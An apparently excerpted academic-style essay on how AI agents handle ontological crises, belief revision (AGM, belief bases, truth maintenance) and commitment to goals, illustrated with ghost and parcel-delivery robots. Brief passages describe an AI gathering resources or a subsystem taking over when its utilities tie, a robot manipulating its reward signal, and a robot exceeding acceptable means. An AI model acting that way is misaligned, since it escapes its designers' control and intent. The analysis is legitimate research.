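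In a small example, a household robot believes that the house has a ghost and wants the ghost to be happy. The house creaks on 20% of nights if the ghost is happy and on 90% if it is unhappy. Knocking on the wall changes the ghost's mood, which otherwise stays the same. The robot then adopts a model without a ghost, in which the house creaks on 55% of nights whatever anyone does. This model has only one state, which φ has to divide between "happy ghost" and "unhappy ghost". De Blanc's total is smallest if φ divides it equally, which also predicts creaking on 55% of nights, matching the new model. The robot therefore gives the empty house a utility of 0.5, halfway between the utilities of a happy ghost and an unhappy one.

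This translation is bad, with a total of about 3.3 where a perfect match would score 0, but the method has no threshold for rejecting bad translations. The error does little damage here because every action leads to the same state, so all the actions tie.

A good match between the models can do more damage than a poor one. Suppose that in the new model the floorboards are either tight and creak on 20% of nights, or loose and creak on 90%, and that a knock on the wall switches them from one state to the other. The two models then have exactly the same structure, so the total is 0. The method treats tight floorboards as a happy ghost, and the robot will knock on the wall whenever the boards are loose. Because the method ignores what the states are called, it cannot distinguish a discovery about what ghosts are from a discovery that there are none.

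Designers could add "none" as an extra old state and set a penalty for using it. But they would also have to choose a utility for "none", which depends on the exact goal. In a house without ghosts, a robot that wants at least one happy ghost has failed, while a robot that wants no unhappy ghosts has succeeded without doing anything.

In his University of Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) calls goals of this kind "warrantless", but his examples involve two different problems. In one example, an agent has to find his sister but doesn't have one. The agent can still know what a sister is, search the records and conclude that he has none, so the goal is defined but unattainable.

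In the other, people in the Middle Ages build a machine to eradicate disease and give it a model in which witches cause disease. The machine kills witches but eventually concludes that killing them does not affect the level of disease. Pärnpuu finds it hard to imagine how the machine could justify replacing "witches cause diseases" with "bacteria and viruses cause diseases", because no law connects the old category to the new one.

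But if the machine measures its success by the level of disease, it doesn't need such a law. It has lost only a means to its goal, and it can look for the real causes of disease. The missing connection matters only if killing witches was the goal itself. In that case, De Blanc's method would still supply a connection, by finding whatever plays the most similar part in the new model. If infected patients predict outbreaks in the new model the way witches did in the old one, the machine might start killing patients.

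### How a translation can fail

According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological Crisis*, an AI that can no longer understand the world at all is no threat. Such a failure also seems unlikely, because an AI usually changes its world model to one that makes better predictions. More probably, the AI would understand the world well but have the wrong utilities. If these depended on something it couldn't control, such as the exact positions of air molecules, all its actions would have equal utility and it might do nothing. If they depended on something it could influence, it would competently pursue a strange goal, though people might notice the strangeness. Errors would be hardest to notice in a new utility function that resembled the old one, because the AI would behave almost as before.

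An AI may not stay idle even when all its actions seem equally good. If it sees a tiny chance that it can affect the outcome, the actions are no longer tied, and it might gather resources in case it finds a way to do so. Another part of a complex system, such as a routine that manages memory, might also keep running and in effect take over. Designers who want the AI to shut down safely in this situation therefore have to build in that behavior.

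Robots that learn their goals from people have a similar problem, usually without an error message. *GIFT* (2026) considers a reward function (which scores what a robot does) trained on demonstrations with a paintbrush. The function may give arbitrary values to a scene with modelling clay, even if the clay has the same role in the task. The change-collecting robot stops when its utility function fails, but a learned function will usually return some number for the clay, and the robot will act on it.

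### Defining the goal by what the robot senses

A designer can avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the map changes. The corridor robot could aim to receive the reading "right end", whether it believes the corridor has four locations or five. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, similarly tries to maximise the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc notes that people and other animals also rely partly on reward.

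He still rejects the approach, because a robot's builders care about what it does to the world. Any reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the robot may learn to manipulate it. The corridor robot might get just as much reward by putting a picture of the right end in front of its camera. The same objection applies to the ghosts, since the person who cares about them would not be satisfied with a convincing recording of cheerful ones.

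### Keeping the old map for judging outcomes

According to Wei Dai, people keep an everyday model of the world that contains themselves, other people and "dumb matter", and use formulas from physics where these improve their predictions. They mostly don't translate their values into physics, so they don't have to decide which movements of particles constitute pain. A robot could do something similar by predicting the future with particle physics, converting the result into a list of household objects and applying its old utility function to the list. If its goal is to collect coins, the conversion requires little more than recognizing objects.

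Designers could go further and keep the robot in its first ontology permanently by specifying its goal and all its possible beliefs in the same terms. The robot then can't have an ontological crisis. It will model any new evidence in the old terms or, if they are too limited, become increasingly confused. For example, a robot that could think only in terms of ghosts would attribute a loose floorboard to a ghost's bad mood. The utility function of such a robot will always apply, though perhaps not to what the designers had in mind.

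Dai doubts that the human approach will work forever. The everyday model assumes one self and clear boundaries between people, so he expects trouble if people can one day make many copies of themselves or merge into group minds.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes that agents divide their experience into states according to what is relevant to their goals, so goals and states depend on each other. This calls into question the idea that the map changes first and the goal has to catch up. Under this proposal, a robot might have the category "coin" because it collects coins, and would presumably be slow to lose it. But that wouldn't help the robot if somebody else installed the new map.

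### Going back to the reasons for a goal

*Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky started, imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The article recommends that they go on valuing warmth and accept that it consists of this motion, rather than despair that the universe contains no basic substance called warmth. Its general rule is that people who learn that X consists of Y should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. This is advice about what to value, and physics neither requires it nor rules it out.

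The advice changes if the goal rests on a false theory. Suppose these people had decided that the valuable thing was caloric, a fluid that supposedly carried heat. They could look for the closest thing to caloric in the real world, which might be electricity. De Blanc's method involves the same kind of search, although it compares structure. Arbital favors going back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory and working out again what they apply to. Similarly, someone who believed that goodness is whatever God wants, and then stopped believing in God, could return to the moral feelings that came before this belief without needing to find a substitute god.

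This seems to be the best response when there is no ghost, if someone knows why the robot was supposed to make the ghost happy. If the owner wanted quiet nights, the robot should fix the floorboards. If the owner was worried that a dead relative was suffering, fixing them wouldn't help.

However, a utility function that is just a list of 1s and 0s contains no reasons for the robot to go back to. Those reasons are in the designers' heads, so the robot needs a way to learn them and a goal that makes them relevant. *GIFT* attempts something similar on a small scale by basing the learned reward on the person's high-level intent, so that the reward can carry over from the paintbrush to the clay.

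Arbital also accepts that consistency alone doesn't favour a rescue, since an agent that has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as one that values the motion of particles. The argument is addressed to people whose values are still unsettled, which may not be true of a robot with a precise utility function.

It is also unclear how far back to go. The Christian belief that God created souls equal helped produce opposition to slavery, so someone who discarded every moral view with a factual mistake in its history might discard equal rights too. We also may not know whether someone would accept a substitute. If someone asks for orange juice and there is none in the fridge, should we bring them lemonade? Arbital uses this question to introduce its related theory of extrapolated volition, which concerns what people would want if they knew all the facts.

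Human experience doesn't settle whether a rescue will work. LessWrong's wiki gives loss of faith as a clear example of an ontological crisis, but Dai thinks it is at most a mild one, since a person who stops believing in gods still believes in themselves, other people and matter. A commenter replied that the effect could be drastic for someone who had put God's wishes above all else, because preferences that had hardly mattered before would now decide everything. Dai takes seriously the possibility that human values have no satisfactory translation into physics. *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that the usual examples have a fairly obvious solution, as the corridor and heat certainly do. A method that handles these examples may still fail on a crisis where people don't know what they would want.

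### Recent proofs about translation

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a theorem about transferring what an agent has learned in one decision problem to another with different states. It links the two problems through more abstract states, and the transferred behaviour covers only those states of the new problem whose abstract description also occurs in the old one. This allows for states with no counterpart, which de Blanc's φ does not. But each problem has its own reward, so the theorem covers the transfer of skills, not goals.

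Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept in one agent's model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another's. Their agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

- Once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
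- X₁ alone is enough to work out its value, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Any two well-separated samples have the same temperature, so measuring either one gives the temperature of both. Once the temperature is known, the details of one sample provide no further information about the other.

If Alice's variable is natural, Bob can calculate it from his own, provided that his variable also accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. This works because any information found in both observations must pass through Bob's variable. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so he is guaranteed to be able to calculate Alice's variable only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it. Both results hold approximately if the conditions hold approximately.

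This is encouraging for de Blanc's temperature agent. If its quantum model agrees with the classical one about suitable measurements on separate samples, and accounts for the connection between them, the agent can calculate temperature in the new model. It can then carry over a utility function that depends only on temperature. The theorem doesn't cover observations on which the models disagree. Many concepts also aren't natural latents, and though these might still have counterparts in the new model, the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

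The theorem doesn't solve the problem of the ghost, however. If the ghost's mood can be worked out from the creaking in either the attic or the cellar alone, and accounts for the whole connection between the two, then the mood is a natural latent. Any new model that predicts the same creaking and explains the connection must contain something from which the mood can be calculated, such as the state of the floorboards. The robot can therefore reliably translate "happy ghost" into its new model even though there is no ghost.

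## A delivery robot whose beliefs contradict each other

An agent can also run into trouble while its goal and its world model use exactly the same terms. Suppose a robot has to take a parcel to Room 214 of an office building. It has read the directory in the lobby, which lists a Room 214 on the second floor, and it has two relevant beliefs:

- d: the directory is correct.
- d → r: if the directory is correct, Room 214 exists.

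Together these imply r, that Room 214 exists. The robot takes the lift to the second floor and drives the length of the corridor, where the even-numbered doors go from 212 straight to 216. It therefore observes ¬r ("not r"), that there is no Room 214. The robot understands what a Room 214 would be, so its goal is defined, but d, d → r and ¬r can't all be true.

Belief revision is the theory of how to change a set of beliefs when new information conflicts with it. It grew out of work by programmers on updating databases and by philosophers on how scientific theories change. Its standard version comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's *On the logic of theory change* (1985) and is known by their initials, AGM. Two of the three had previously studied changes in legal codes, which raise a similar problem because repealing a law achieves nothing if two other laws together imply it.

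### Adding and removing beliefs

AGM represents everything the robot believes as a set of sentences, K. If Cn(A) stands for all the logical consequences of a set A, then K = Cn(K), so K already contains everything that follows from it. There are three ways to change K:

- Expansion, K + p, adds p and removes nothing. The result is Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes enough beliefs that p no longer follows, and adds nothing.
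- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever it has to for the result to be consistent.

Expansion works if the robot learns that the lift is slow, because that conflicts with nothing in K. But expanding K by ¬r would put r and ¬r in the same set, and by explosion the robot would then believe every sentence. Deleting r wouldn't be enough, because d and d → r would imply it again, so the robot also has to give up at least one of those.

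The Levi identity, which bears the name of the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two operations:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here the new information p is ¬r, so the robot first stops believing r and then adds ¬r. Between the two steps it believes neither that the room exists nor that it doesn't, so adding ¬r doesn't create a contradiction.

AGM also sets conditions, called postulates, that any rational revision should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic ones.

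| Postulate | In symbols | What it requires of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | It believes everything that follows from its new beliefs. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | It believes the new information. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | It adds nothing that doesn't follow from its old beliefs and the new information. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If the new information doesn't conflict with its beliefs, it removes nothing. |
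| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is consistent | It doesn't end up with a contradiction, unless the new information is itself contradictory. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | The wording of the new information makes no difference. |

Two supplementary postulates cover new information that combines two sentences.

A method can meet all six conditions and still throw away every old belief whenever new information conflicts with any of them. A robot using this method would respond to the missing door by forgetting where the lift is and how much charge it has left. Logicians have proposed extra postulates, compatible with the original six, that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

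### Choosing which belief to give up

The robot would presumably rather keep as much as it can. Two sets contain the observation and as many of the other beliefs as consistency allows:

- {d, ¬r}. The directory is correct and there is no Room 214, so the directory can't have listed one. The robot gives up d → r and concludes that it misread the sign, perhaps taking 241 for 214.
- {d → r, ¬r}. A correct directory would have meant that there was a Room 214, and there isn't one. The robot gives up d and concludes that the directory is wrong.

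The set {d, d → r} is consistent too, but it leaves out the observation, which Success requires the robot to keep.

Alchourrón and colleagues proposed partial meet contraction, in which the agent selects the best of the largest sets that don't imply the unwanted belief and keeps only what the selected sets have in common. They apply it to K with all its consequences, but if the robot's language contains only d and r, the outcomes are the same as in the list above. If the robot considers the two sets equally good, it keeps what they share, which is ¬r. It then knows that either the directory or its reading of the directory is wrong, but not which.

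The robot needs a ranking of its beliefs to break the tie. Gärdenfors called his version epistemic entrenchment and based it on how useful a belief is for inquiry and deliberation, so a law of nature would usually rank above a single fact. The robot's designers might prefer to rank beliefs by reliability. If the robot almost never misreads a sign but lobby directories are often out of date, then d → r ranks above d.

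The entrenchment rule for giving up a belief p, provided that p isn't a truth of logic, is to keep another belief q only if "p or q" ranks above p. The robot has to give up r, so it checks its other two beliefs as follows:

1. "r or (d → r)" is logically equivalent to d → r, because r on its own already implies d → r. This ranks above r, because the robot believes r only on the strength of the directory. It keeps d → r.
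2. "r or d" also has no support apart from the directory, so it ranks no higher than r. The robot drops d.

It then adds ¬r and infers ¬d, that the directory is wrong.

AGM does not determine the ranking. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) points out that the theory offers little guidance on how to get a ranking from users, data or experts. If the designers had ranked d highest, the robot's beliefs would have been just as consistent, but it would have rejected its own reading and might have gone looking for Room 241.

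### What happens to the goal

Revision takes a set of beliefs and a sentence, and returns a set of beliefs. The robot's utility function, which assigns 1 to the parcel being in Room 214 and 0 to anything else, is neither an input nor an output. So revision doesn't change the robot's goal.

The robot changes what it believes about the goal. Let a be "I can deliver the parcel to Room 214". Before the trip, the robot believed both a and a → r, since nobody can deliver a parcel to a room that doesn't exist. Once it accepts ¬r, it infers ¬a and drops any forecast of the delivery, such as "the parcel will be in Room 214 by noon".

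The robot now believes, without contradiction, that its goal is unattainable. Its response depends on how it plans. But the robot still has the goal, so it can start pursuing it again if a caretaker shows it that Room 214 is behind a fire door.

Designers could also store goals in K, for instance by writing preferences as sentences of the form "x is at least as good as y". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have applied AGM to preferences in this way, though it seems to need some modification. The missing door still wouldn't force the robot to change its preferences, because "a delivered parcel is at least as good as an undelivered one" is compatible with there being no Room 214. But norms can conflict with each other. If one standing order requires the robot to deliver every parcel before noon and another bans it from the second floor until one o'clock, it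 has to ignore one of them in this case, and choosing which is much like choosing which belief to drop.

### New information that contradicts itself

The Consistency postulate makes a necessary exception for contradictory input. Suppose the building's server sends the robot the corrupted message "Room 214 is locked and Room 214 is not locked." Success requires the robot to believe the message, and Closure requires it to believe everything that follows from it, which is every sentence in the robot's language.

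It also can't recover afterwards. The only logically closed set that contains a contradiction is the set of all sentences, so two robots with completely different maps would have identical beliefs after receiving such a message, and nothing in those beliefs would show which map each robot had before. This is a real collapse, much like the one Loosemore predicted, but it comes from a bad message rather than a conflict with a goal.

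The robot can avoid contradictory beliefs if it can refuse input. In credibility-limited revision, designers specify a set C of sentences that the robot may accept. If p is in C, the robot revises by p as usual, and otherwise it leaves its beliefs K unchanged. If the designers keep contradictions out of C, the robot rejects the corrupted message. David Makinson's screened revision instead protects a core of beliefs, and the robot accepts only input that is consistent with the core. A contradiction is inconsistent with any core, so the robot always rejects it.

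Designers have to be careful about which beliefs they put in the robot's core, because a robot that refuses input may refuse something true. If the core contains both d and d → r, the robot will reject the observation that there is no Room 214 and may keep searching the corridor. If the core contains only d, the robot will accept the observation but has to conclude that it misread the directory, however good its eyesight is.

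An agent with credences can have a similar problem even without a contradiction. Conditionalisation divides by the credence in the new information, so if the robot was certain of r, learning ¬r would mean dividing by 0. AGM handles this case easily, since revision is meant for giving up firm beliefs. The usual remedy is to give ¬r a tiny credence, such as 0.00001, instead of 0. But once the robot has conditionalised on ¬r, its credence in r is 0, and the same problem arises if the caretaker then shows it the fire door. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a model in which firm beliefs can fall short of certainty by an infinitely small amount. It behaves like AGM for consistent input, but contradictory input leaves the agent's firm beliefs unchanged.

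### Contradictions the robot discovers by thinking

Suppose the robot never goes to the second floor. Its memory contains the directory and a floor plan, which shows no Room 214. It has read both but hasn't compared them. Later, while charging, it works out that they can't both be correct.

AGM can't represent this discovery because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. If the directory and the floor plan conflict, K already contained every sentence at breakfast, since a contradiction entails every sentence. At lunchtime the robot learns that certain sentences can't all be true. That is a fact of logic, and K contains all facts of logic from the start, so in AGM it isn't new information.

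Levi defends the assumption by saying that K contains what the agent is *committed* to believing, which is usually more than it actually believes. A person who believes the axioms of arithmetic is committed to theorems she has never heard of. This makes AGM a reasonable enough standard for reasoners to aim at. But it doesn't help the robot at breakfast, whose contradictory beliefs commit it, on this reading, to believing everything.

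Omniscience is also hard to implement. K is usually infinite, so no robot can store it sentence by sentence. Almeida and Casals report that AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, which roughly means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In the worst case, a program may have to check a large share of the possible combinations of facts, and thirty yes-or-no facts about a building can combine in more than a billion ways.

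Hansson and others developed belief bases as a more realistic alternative. A belief base is a set of sentences, usually finite, that the agent holds in their own right, without all their consequences. The agent loses a belief it merely derived from the base when the belief's support is removed, so two robots with exactly the same beliefs can react differently to news. Suppose the first has the base {d, r}, because its owner told it about the room, and the second has {d, d → r}. If a receptionist then tells them that the directory is wrong, the first robot still believes the room is 214, while the second no longer has an opinion about the room.

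Bases also avoid AGM's odd recovery postulate, which requires an agent that gives up p and then gets it back to regain all its old beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. The reader then learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Under the recovery postulate, the reader would have to believe in both the son and the daughter again, even though their only source is a novel. With a belief base, the reader believes only that she had a child.

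Contradictory bases can differ from each other, which is their most useful feature for the robot. The base {d, d → r, ¬r} is contradictory, but it still contains three particular sentences, so the robot can repair it. One method is to find every smallest group of sentences that produces a contradiction and remove at least one sentence from each. Here the only such group contains all three sentences, and the ranking selects d for removal. The robot can even add ¬r before removing d, which would be disastrous in AGM.

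Belief bases explain how the robot could repair the conflict between the directory and the floor plan without losing all its other beliefs, but they don't describe how it failed to notice the conflict until lunchtime. The theory assumes the robot knows what the various subsets of its base imply, because it needs this to decide what to remove. The theory also counts the robot as believing all the consequences of its base.

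Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in the late 1970s, come closer. In these programs, one component draws inferences and another records the reasons for them. The delivery robot might use one as follows:

1. It infers r and records that r depends on d and d → r. It plans a route and records that the route depends on r.
2. It infers ¬r from the floor plan, records the reasons for that too, and marks r and ¬r as a contradiction.
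3. It follows the records back to the assumptions behind both, and withdraws one of them, say d.
4. It withdraws r and the route, unless they have other support. It keeps the records, so that if the directory turns out to be right after all, it doesn't have to work everything out again.

Such a robot reacts to a contradiction only after deriving it. It can hold conflicting assumptions all morning, deliver other parcels without trouble, and start the repair at lunchtime. But it may act on those assumptions before it finds the contradiction, and it can't tell from the records how likely it is that one is still hidden. To estimate that, it would need credences in statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted.

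Models of belief change for reasoners with limited time and memory date back to at least 1999. The latest one named in the encyclopedia's entry, which was revised in July 2026, is from 2013. Almeida and Casals think the theory of belief bases is now mature enough to build into real agents, and that programmers should look again at the algorithms of the 1970s and 1980s, which had to run on slow machines. They leave the design of such agents to later work. They also say that researchers still poorly understand how much of AGM's guarantee of rational behaviour holds when a program takes shortcuts, as any real robot must.

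### Keeping the contradiction

A robot that reasons in a paraconsistent logic can avoid explosion without repairing its beliefs. In the philosopher Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, for example, a sentence can be true, false or both. An inference is valid if its conclusion is true or both whenever all its premises are true or both.

Suppose that d is both true and false, and that r is only false. Then ¬r is true and d is at least true. In this logic d → r means "¬d or r", which is at least true because ¬d is. So all three of the robot's beliefs are at least true, but "Room 216 is full of penguins" can still be only false, which means it doesn't follow from them.

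The main objection is that this logic is too weak to be useful. In the case just described, d and d → r are both at least true but r is only false, so the robot can't even infer r from d and d → r. Ordinary inferences that have nothing to do with the directory fail too. If the robot knows that the parcel is in its left or right compartment, and that the left one doesn't contain it, the robot still can't conclude that the parcel is in the right one, because the logic has to allow for "the parcel is in the left compartment" being both true and false.

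Priest replied by letting reasoners assume that the world is as consistent as their beliefs allow. In this version of the logic, the robot considers only the cases in which as few sentences as possible are both true and false. The robot still has contradictory beliefs about the directory, but it can conclude that the parcel is on the right because its beliefs about the compartments are consistent.

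This seems to answer the objection, but the robot will behave differently from one that has revised its beliefs. It still believes d, d → r and ¬r. It no longer infers that Room 214 exists, because in one of the cases it considers, r is false and not also true. But it still trusts the directory and will consult it for the next address, while a robot that gave up d won't. Tolerating contradictions therefore makes most sense as a way to keep working until the robot has time to repair its beliefs.

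### Replacing the assumptions the designers made

In AGM, the robot's ranking determines which belief it gives up. *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery* (Cignarale and Kuznets, 2023) is about agents that have no such ranking and find that a built-in assumption must be wrong. Normally an engineer would have to correct the assumption and restart the system. Cignarale and Kuznets want the agents to do this themselves, because large networks of programs are becoming too complex for engineers to supervise.

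The agents in the paper believe whatever is true in every situation they consider possible, and each observation rules some situations out. If an observation rules out all of them, the agent's beliefs are contradictory and it believes every statement. The paper treats this state as a signal to look for new assumptions, not as the end of the agent.

One of their examples is a puzzle in which two players each receive a natural number and know that the numbers are consecutive. Ann has 1 and Bob has 2 (the names are added here). Ann learned that the natural numbers start at 1, Bob learned that they start at 0, and neither knows about the difference. Ann announces that she knows Bob's number. Bob believes that she has either 1, and can't tell whether he has 0 or 2, or 3, and can't tell whether he has 2 or 4. Her announcement rules out both, so his beliefs now contradict each other. Then it occurs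 to him that Ann may not count 0. In that case she would know his number if she had 1 but not if she had 3, so she must have 1.

To make this repair, Bob needs a new picture of how things are and a separate picture of how Ann sees them. The two must fit together, but the method otherwise leaves him free to guess. If he had guessed that Ann also counts negative numbers, that wouldn't have explained her announcement, and he would have had to try again. Cignarale and Kuznets suggest some rules of thumb, such as not returning to an assumption that has already failed, but they admit that success is largely a matter of luck. Their agents are still logically omniscient about the situations they consider, so they notice every contradiction immediately.

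A repair can also remove a contradiction but leave the agent with a false belief. In another example, three children play in the mud every day and have come to assume that at least two of them always get dirty faces. None can see her own face. One day all three stay clean. Each child sees two clean faces, which contradicts the assumption, so she privately replaces it with the assumption that at least one child is dirty, and concludes that it must be her. When their father asks anyone who knows whether she is dirty to step forward, all three do. This surprises none of them, because each child supposes that the other two can see mud on her face, still hold the old assumption, and therefore think they are dirty too. Each also thinks the others must now be hopelessly confused, so she learns nothing from what they do next.

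## An agent that believes its goal is impossible

The parcel robot is standing between Rooms 212 and 216, convinced that Room 214 doesn't exist. A pure expected-utility maximiser would rescore its options and choose the least wasteful, as the navigation app did when no route could reach the station in time. But a robot that rescored its options after every metre would hardly move. Designers therefore often have a robot commit to a plan, which means they must also decide when it should give the plan up.

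The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that an intention, the state of having settled on a plan, is more than a combination of beliefs and desires. Computer scientists built on his work to design belief-desire-intention agents, which store all three separately. Much of the theory of these agents consists of rules for dropping goals, so it applies directly to the robot's situation.

### Keeping a goal until there is no hope

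In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, tried to specify how an agent is committed to its goals by stating when it may drop them. Their basic notion is the persistent goal. An agent has p as a persistent goal if it wants p to become true, believes that p is not true yet, and will not stop wanting it before it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, gives a definition in symbols that amounts to this:

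P-GOAL(p) = GOAL(LATER p) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER p))

Here GOAL and BEL stand for what the agent wants and believes, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and □¬p means that p is false from now on. LATER p means that p is false now but true at some later time. BEFORE(a, b) means that if b ever happens, a happens first. If p is "the parcel is in Room 214", the robot is allowed to give up when it concludes that there is no such room, but not because its battery is low or the corridor is long.

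The definition only permits the robot to drop the goal, but Cohen and Levesque also assume that agents are realistic, which requires the robot to drop it. They represent a goal as a set of possible courses of events that the agent has chosen, and a realistic agent chooses only courses it believes possible. To have the delivery as a goal, the robot must choose at least one course, and the parcel must reach Room 214 in every course it chooses. Once the robot believes that the parcel can't reach Room 214, it has no such course to choose and can't keep the goal.

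As a side effect, anything the robot believes is inevitable counts as one of its goals, because it is true in every course of events the robot could choose. The robot therefore has the "goal" that the parcel never reaches Room 214. It won't work towards this, and the result mostly shows that "goal" has a technical meaning here.

The robot's utility function can stay the same throughout. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) allows for this by distinguishing desires from goals. Goals are desires that the agent has chosen and believes it can achieve, and they must be consistent with each other, while desires in general can conflict. The robot may still rank a delivered parcel above an undelivered one, but delivery is now only a desire.

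### Blind, single-minded and open-minded robots

Rao and Georgeff represent the future as a tree, where each branch is something the agent could do. A statement is "optional" if it is true on at least one branch and "inevitable" if it is true on all of them. Two compatibility conditions connect intentions, goals and beliefs. Let α be a statement about what is optional, such as "on some branch, the parcel eventually reaches Room 214":

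- INTEND(α) → GOAL(α)
- GOAL(α) → BEL(α)

An agent can intend a delivery only if it believes that a delivery is possible, but it doesn't have to believe that it will succeed. It also doesn't have to want everything it expects, because Rao and Georgeff let the agent choose only some of the branches it believes in. A patient who is certain that a filling will hurt can intend the filling without intending the pain. For the same reason, the robot no longer has the odd goal of non-delivery.

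They then define three commitment strategies, which differ in when the agent may drop an intention. The table applies them to the missing door and to a case where the room exists but the sender cancels the delivery.

| Strategy | The robot keeps the intention until | At the missing door | If the sender cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has delivered the parcel | It keeps searching | It delivers anyway |
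| Single-minded | it believes it has delivered the parcel, or no longer believes that it can | It stops | It delivers anyway |
| Open-minded | it believes it has delivered the parcel, or no longer has the delivery as a goal | It stops | It stops, if it drops the goal |

The open-minded robot stops at the missing door because it no longer believes that a delivery is possible, and the second compatibility condition says that an agent can't have a goal it doesn't believe is possible.

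A blind robot intends the delivery until it believes it has succeeded. If it also satisfies the compatibility conditions, it must believe the delivery is possible for as long as it intends it. So it can't learn that Room 214 doesn't exist while it still intends the delivery. Rao and Georgeff also assume that agents don't put things off forever, so every intention ends at some point. Because a blind robot's intention can end only when it believes it has succeeded, they prove that the robot will eventually believe it has delivered the parcel.

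A robot with a working camera cannot guarantee that. An engineer who builds a blind robot will have to give up the compatibility conditions, and the robot will then patrol the corridor while believing there is nothing to find. This wastes its battery, but its beliefs are consistent and it still has a good map.

The computer scientist Munindar Singh pointed out a similarly surprising result of Cohen and Levesque's theory. Cohen and Levesque prove that p will come true if an agent has p as a persistent goal, is always right when it believes p, and doesn't come to believe that p is hopeless before dropping the goal. The proof assumes that no agent pursues a goal forever, so the agent must eventually drop this one. It may do so only if it believes that p is true or hopeless, and the theorem rules out the belief that p is hopeless. The agent must therefore believe p, and it is right. As Creel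 reports, Singh took p to be the claim that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, was on top of Mount Everest. By the theorem, Kohl would get there because Singh wanted it and never lost hope, though neither of them had to do anything about it. The theory therefore needs an account of what the agent can do, as well as a rule for dropping goals.

The two theories also differ on what the robot should do when it is unsure. Suppose a receptionist tells the robot that the directory is unreliable. The robot no longer believes that Room 214 exists, but it doesn't believe that the room is missing either. Cohen and Levesque's robot must carry on, because it may give up only if it believes that the delivery will never happen. Rao and Georgeff's single-minded robot must stop, because it no longer believes that the delivery is possible. Carrying on seems more sensible here, since the robot could take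 the lift and find out whether the room exists. Rao and Georgeff's robot would do this only if its designers gave it the separate goal of finding out.

### What a higher goal changes

So far the robot has stopped, and nothing in these rules gives it anything else to do. People in its position usually do have something else to do, because they wanted the thing for a reason. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, include the reason in a slightly different definition of a persistent goal, as a further condition q:

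PGOAL(p, q) = BEL(¬p) ∧ GOAL(◇p) ∧ UNTIL([BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p) ∨ BEL(¬q)], GOAL(◇p))

◇p means that p is true now or at some later time, and UNTIL(a, b) means that b stays true until a becomes true. The agent now also drops the goal when it believes that q, its reason for the goal, no longer holds. Typically q is the statement that the agent has some higher goal, which makes p a subgoal.

Suppose the robot wants to deliver the parcel to Room 214 because it wants to serve the sender, who wants a Dr Osei to have it. If Dr Osei collects the parcel in the lobby, the sender has what she wanted and the robot can stop, even if Room 214 exists and the parcel never reached it. A robot that wanted only to deliver the parcel to Room 214 would need to get it back to achieve its goal.

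When the robot finds the door missing, it drops the subgoal but still wants to serve the sender, so it asks her for a new address. Suppose it assigns a utility of 1 to Dr Osei getting the parcel. Asking the sender might give a 0.9 chance of this, leaving the parcel at reception 0.6, and standing in the corridor 0. A robot that assigns a utility of 1 only to the parcel being in Room 214 scores all three options at 0, so it has no reason to ask the sender. The two robots have the same beliefs about the building and may have behaved identically until they reached the second floor.

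The robot's highest goal hasn't changed, though an observer who knew only about Room 214 might say the robot had rewritten its goal. The new address is a means to that highest goal, just as the old one was, and somebody had to give the robot that goal before it set out. A robot might recover the same way when a new map makes its goal meaningless, provided it knows what the goal was for.

A higher goal gives the robot more freedom, which brings its own risks. A robot whose only goal is to serve the sender might open the parcel to look for an address, or follow Dr Osei home. Designers who add a higher goal to make a robot flexible also have to limit the means it may use. The higher goal can also be impossible. If Dr Osei doesn't exist either, the robot has to find out what the sender wanted from Dr Osei, and eventually it reaches a goal that serves no further goal.

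Other people may depend on a goal the robot has given up. Levesque and colleagues imagine two drivers in a convoy, where A leads until B knows the way home. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal of leading him there. Under the rules for a single agent, he could then speed off and leave B puzzled. They therefore give team members a weaker kind of goal. A member who privately discovers that the joint goal is impossible stops pursuing it, but must try to bring about a shared belief that it is impossible. If the robot shares the delivery with a dispatcher, it should send him a message saying that the delivery is impossible before it returns to its charger.

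They prove that this duty lasts until both partners share the belief that the goal is impossible or achieved, but only if the agent doesn't change its mind about the impossibility. They also assume that the partners can always reach agreement. A robot in a lift without a signal would need a further rule, such as a time at which the joint commitment expires.

### Revising beliefs and intentions together

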